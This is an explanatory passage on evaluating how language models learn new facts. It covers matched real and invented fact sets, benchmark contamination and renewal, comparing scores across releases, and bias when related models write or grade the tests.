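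New News includes revisions and indirect questions. In one item, an astrophysicist detects a signal in Morse code from an alien civilisation, and the question is whether we are alone in the universe. Larger Qwen models usually answered the dataset's questions well when the item was in the prompt, but poorly after ordinary training on the item alone. Training on questions and answers the models wrote themselves closed much of the gap, especially for mathematics and coding. Training on paraphrases helped less, although someone who tested only direct recall would naturally choose it.

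### Ranking many methods on matched facts

Researchers often test a new learning method on only one kind of fact. Shenfeld and colleagues used real disasters to test self-distillation, in which a model with a worked answer in its prompt teaches a copy without one, and found that it beat ordinary training on example answers. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) follows much of their design but replaces the disasters with 1,125 facts about 200 invented entities, to rule out leaks from earlier training. It reports that a rival method, which merges models, works better than self-distillation. Because the two papers also compare different methods, they don't show whether self-distillation would still beat ordinary training on the invented facts, or whether merging would beat self-distillation on the disasters. *MixSD* (2026), which proposes another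 form of self-distillation, uses only invented facts for similar reasons.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) comes closer to a direct check. It first tests its method on artificial biographies, then repeats the experiment with real facts that the model demonstrably doesn't know, in case the first result depended on templated text. One set covers Powerball lottery draws. Lottery numbers are real but random, so an evaluator can calculate the chance of guessing them as exactly as for an invented attribute. But the paper checks only one method this way, so it can't show whether a ranking of several methods would also hold for real facts.

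To settle this, researchers would have to train the same model with many methods on real and invented facts that match in other respects. They could start with a month of post-cutoff news and make a second version in which every person, place and organisation has an invented name, used consistently across the articles. The sentences, questions and support counts would otherwise stay the same, so the main difference would be that the renamed facts no longer connect to anything the model knows. A third version could state the renamed facts in template sentences, with each fact appearing as often as before, to show how much the form of the text matters.

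With n methods, the agreement between two rankings is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where C is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. This measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Ten methods would give 45 pairs. The methods should include close competitors, and the researchers should run each one several times, so that they don't mistake chance differences for real disagreements.

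Even two sets of real news won't give identical rankings, so the researchers would also need to compare the ranking from September's news with the one from October's. If τ is 0.8 between the two months and also 0.8 between September's news and its renamed copy, the invented facts are as good a guide to the ranking as another month of real ones. If τ is only 0.3 for the renamed copy, a method's success on invented facts is a poor guide to how it will compare with other methods on real news.

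## Keeping a test clean after it is published

A ranking of methods on news from September 2025 is useful only while that news is new to the tested model. It will always be new to Gemma 3, whose weights don't change, but it is already old for Claude Opus 5.5, whose stated cutoff is June 2026. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which Da Yu and colleagues tested private synthetic text on medical abstracts from the first week of August 2023. The abstracts came out after the cutoff of Llama 2 7B, the model that generated the text, but may not be new to later model families.

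Researchers who only want to compare training methods can keep using an old test if they also keep using an old model, though they then learn less about current models. Anyone who wants to test new models needs a way to renew the test or keep it out of the models' training data.

### How news and fiction age

News articles are already online, so they enter later training data even if nobody publishes the test. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with weekly news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024. They asked GPT-4 Turbo the questions without any documents, and it did better on the older ones. Its accuracy fell sharply for quizzes from around March 2023, several months before its stated cutoff of December 2023. They conclude that using recent news only postpones the problem until developers train new models.

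Glockner and colleagues built NeoQA, an open-book test based on 1,800 news articles about invented events. GPT-4o wrote both the articles and the questions. They expect the test to remain reliable for future models because the events never happened, but this holds only while the articles stay out of training data. They therefore encrypted the released dataset, so that crawlers collect only unreadable text, and chose a licence that forbids sharing altered versions. However, one person could defeat the encryption by decrypting the files and reposting them, and the paper prints some of the facts and questions in plain text.

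A fixed set of invented entities can go from unknown to widely available in a day. GEMINON's documents are not encrypted. The GEMINON and NEWS datasets went up on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, around late April 2026, according to the lead author's activity log there. A crawler could have collected them before Claude Opus 5.5's cutoff, though this doesn't show that Anthropic trained on them. The team also posted about 2.4 million entries of synthetic text based on GEMINON. Some of it rewords the same facts, so a developer who filters out exact copies of the original corpus may still train on those facts.

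How much a leak matters depends on its size. The ContinuousBench paper prints only a few articles about Boreling, and the Gemma models learned very little about creatures that had only one article each. The full corpus, by contrast, mentions most attributes of a typical creature more than 1,500 times.

GEMINON's program is public, so an evaluator can easily check for a leak by generating a hundred new creatures and putting their names and attributes into the question templates. If a new model correctly answers 6% of the questions about the published creatures and 1% of those about the new ones, its training data probably included GEMINON or text derived from it. News tests have no equally simple control, because nobody can generate an unpublished set of real events from the same month.

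### New releases, new worlds and private questions

Liu and colleagues plan to release a new version of ContinuousBench every quarter, with a new month of news and a new set of creatures. On 26 July 2026, their project page still listed only the September 2025 news and one GEMINON corpus. They had posted the datasets about three months earlier, so a second release was only just due. It is unclear whether one has appeared since.

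Common Crawl publishes its news files daily (*News Dataset Available*, 2016), so the supply of raw news doesn't limit the schedule. But seven months passed between the events in the NEWS track and the posting of the dataset, and a model trained in that interval could have learned the facts before the test came out. A quarterly schedule will help with the newest models only if this delay also shrinks.

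OKBench has almost no delay because it uses the previous day's articles, but its questions are still about news and will age like those in any other news test. Li and colleagues ask users to share a snapshot of the questions so that others can repeat the test, but sharing it also puts the exact questions online.

PhantomWiki goes further and generates a new world for each evaluation. According to Gong and colleagues, generating a world of 10,000 people, with its articles and questions, takes about 21 seconds, and one of a million people takes just under four hours. There is no danger of running out of worlds. Even 50 people form 1,225 pairs, each of whom may or may not be friends, which allows

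2^1225 ≈ 10^369

different patterns of friendship before the program has chosen any jobs or hobbies. Many of these patterns are very unlikely at a given friendship rate, but the chance of drawing the same world twice is still negligible.

GEMINON costs far more to renew than PhantomWiki because it uses a language model instead of templates to write its documents. One full corpus takes about 239,000 requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, calculated from the numbers in Liu and colleagues' account.

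A new world still uses the same sentence templates and lists of jobs and hobbies, so a model trained on earlier worlds may learn or search it more easily, even though the model has no information about the new people. Evaluators should choose their own random seed, because running the same program with the same seed and settings will probably produce the same world.

Keeping a test private is another option, but it suits some designs better than others. Researchers using ContinuousBench need its corpus to produce their synthetic text, so the corpus has to be public, and withholding only the questions would leave all the answers in public documents. A private test would need a private corpus too, and its owner would have to run every method. Errors would also be harder to find. Outsiders can find the faulty options in FictionalQA only because its questions are public. If the tested model is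 available only through its developer's service, the evaluator also has to send the questions to the developer.

### What upkeep costs

A test that needs regular updates works only as long as somebody keeps making them. XFACTA, a collection of claims for testing automated fact-checkers, was supposed to be updated so that its claims stayed newer than models' training data. He et al. report that its maintainers last updated it in August 2025. GPT-5.2's stated training cutoff is the same month, so going by dates alone, none of XFACTA's claims can be assumed to be new to that model.

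He and colleagues found one other regularly updated collection, VERITAS, which draws on 108 fact-checking organisations and updates automatically every quarter. Its code and data were not public when they wrote, so they had to collect their own claims. Li and colleagues give a similar example from programming. When they wrote in 2025, LiveCodeBench's public releases reached only June 2024, and updating it still required some manual work.

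Automation reduces the labour but makes the test depend on other companies' models. Li and colleagues warn that changes to GPT-4.1, or to access to it, could make OKBench harder to reproduce. Replacing the model that screens the questions would also change the test. A replacement with a later training cutoff would answer more of the news questions closed-book, and the evaluator would drop those questions even if they were still new to the model under test.

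### Comparing scores from different releases

Glockner and colleagues object that regular updates make progress hard to track, because each update contains different questions. A month with an election and a major tournament may produce more well-reported facts than a quieter one. The share of old facts also varies. OKBench's set for 22 March 2025 includes a question about when the boxer George Foreman was born, an old fact that was in the news because he had just died.

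Suppose that researchers test method A on one release and method B on the next, using the same starting model:

| | Method A, release 1 | Method B, release 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 20% |
| Training on the original corpus | 60% | 90% |
| Training with the method | 46% | 58% |
| Gain over no training, in points | 36 | 38 |
| Share of the original corpus's gain | 72% | 54% |

Method B has the higher score and the larger gain. Its normalised gain, which treats 100% as the best possible result, is also higher, at 48% against 40%. But training on the original documents raised accuracy by only 50 points on the first release and by 70 on the second. The share of that gain which a method achieves is

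(method − no training) / (original corpus − no training).

A did much better by this measure. With 560 questions per release, the standard error on the difference between the two shares is about 6 points if the runs are independent. A gap of 18 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 5 or 10 points could be.

ContinuousBench allows this correction by requiring three reference runs for every model and setting. One tests the model without training, one trains it on the original corpus, and one trains it on synthetic text made without privacy protection. Researchers can also run one fixed model, such as Gemma 3 4B, on every release to see how much harder or easier the questions have become for that model.

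The correction assumes that a method achieves the same share of the gain on every kind of question, which the NEWS results contradict. For the 4B model, private text at ε = 100 achieved 6% of the original corpus's gain on questions with 200 to 399 supporting articles and 64% on those with at least 800. Suppose one release has 80% of its questions in the lower band and the rest in the upper, and the next has the reverse. If the method's accuracy in each band stayed the same, it would achieve 23% of the gain on the first release and 56% on the second, even after the correction. Researchers can avoid this by reporting each band separately or by weighting the bands equally in every release.

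Reference runs on a fixed model also don't measure how much of a release a newer model has already learned. Gemma 3 might score equally low on two releases even though a model with a later cutoff was trained on news of the events in one of them, so each tested model needs its own run without training. Gemma's baseline may also fall from one release to the next just because the news is further in time from its training data.

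The safest way to compare two methods is to run both on the same release. This means repeating older experiments every quarter, which requires a lot of computing for the methods that ContinuousBench was built to test. Liu and colleagues' private generators, for example, took about 5.3 times as much computing time as ordinary ones.

Releases of invented facts should be easier to compare than months of news. If the program that generates the invented worlds and its settings stay the same, the worlds differ only by chance, and an evaluator can average results over several of them. Gong and colleagues use three worlds for each setting and report the standard error across them. However, if a language model writes the documents, replacing it with a newer model could change how clearly the documents state the facts.

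### When the writer and the tested model are related

A model can have an advantage on a test it has never seen if a related model wrote the test. For example, Google makes both the Gemini models that helped build ContinuousBench and the Gemma models that Liu and colleagues tested.

The tested model may make the same guesses as the test's writer. Glockner and colleagues tried to prevent predictable plots by having GPT-4o propose several incompatible continuations after each event and choosing one at random. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, also from OpenAI, a sample of 250 four-option questions without the articles, so chance alone would give 25%. It got 53.6% right on questions that combine two facts and 24.4% on questions about the number of days between events. They found no obvious clues in the questions it had answered correctly, and suggest that it may have benefited because the text came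 from a similar distribution to its own.

Ordinary guessing could also explain the result. One question asks what a critic doubted about an ethical certification programme, and the answer is whether it would be robust enough to address systemic issues. Many models might guess that, but they would have little basis for guessing an answer that is a number of days. Glockner and colleagues did not report the same test for models from other companies, so the result shows that the questions can be guessed but does not establish that shared origin is the cause.

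Studies of other tasks give more direct evidence. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write test material and grade the answers, mainly for machine translation. Each step favoured the model that performed it, and the combined bias led each model to rank itself first. Asking for varied texts did not remove the bias, because each model kept its own style. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally did better on benchmarks they had written themselves. Both studies tested models on their own benchmarks, so they don't show how large the advantage is for a different model from the same company. The translation results also may not carry over to a test of invented facts, which has a fixed answer key, because a translation task has many acceptable answers.

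Filtering can also favour the model that wrote the questions. Glockner and colleagues removed 42.5% of their questions because GPT-4o could not answer them from the facts it had used to write them. This removes many faulty questions, but GPT-4o has already answered all the remaining ones correctly. Closed-book screening has the opposite effect, because it removes questions that the screening model can answer without seeing the facts.

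Shared guessing habits can't have helped much on GEMINON before training, when both Gemma models scored about 1%, and exact matching uses no judge model that could favour Gemma. The NEWS track is more exposed to such bias because a Gemini model judges the answers. Having another company's model grade a sample would show whether Gemini scores Gemma's answers too highly. Any such bias matters less when every method uses Gemma than when Gemma is compared with Llama.

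To measure the advantage, an evaluator could randomly split the invented entities into two halves, then have Gemini write the documents and questions for one half and a GPT model write them for the other. Suppose Gemma gains 60 points on Gemini's half and 50 on GPT's, while Llama gains 55 and 52. Both gain more on Gemini's half, Gemma by 10 points and Llama by 3, so Gemma's extra advantage on that half is 7 points.
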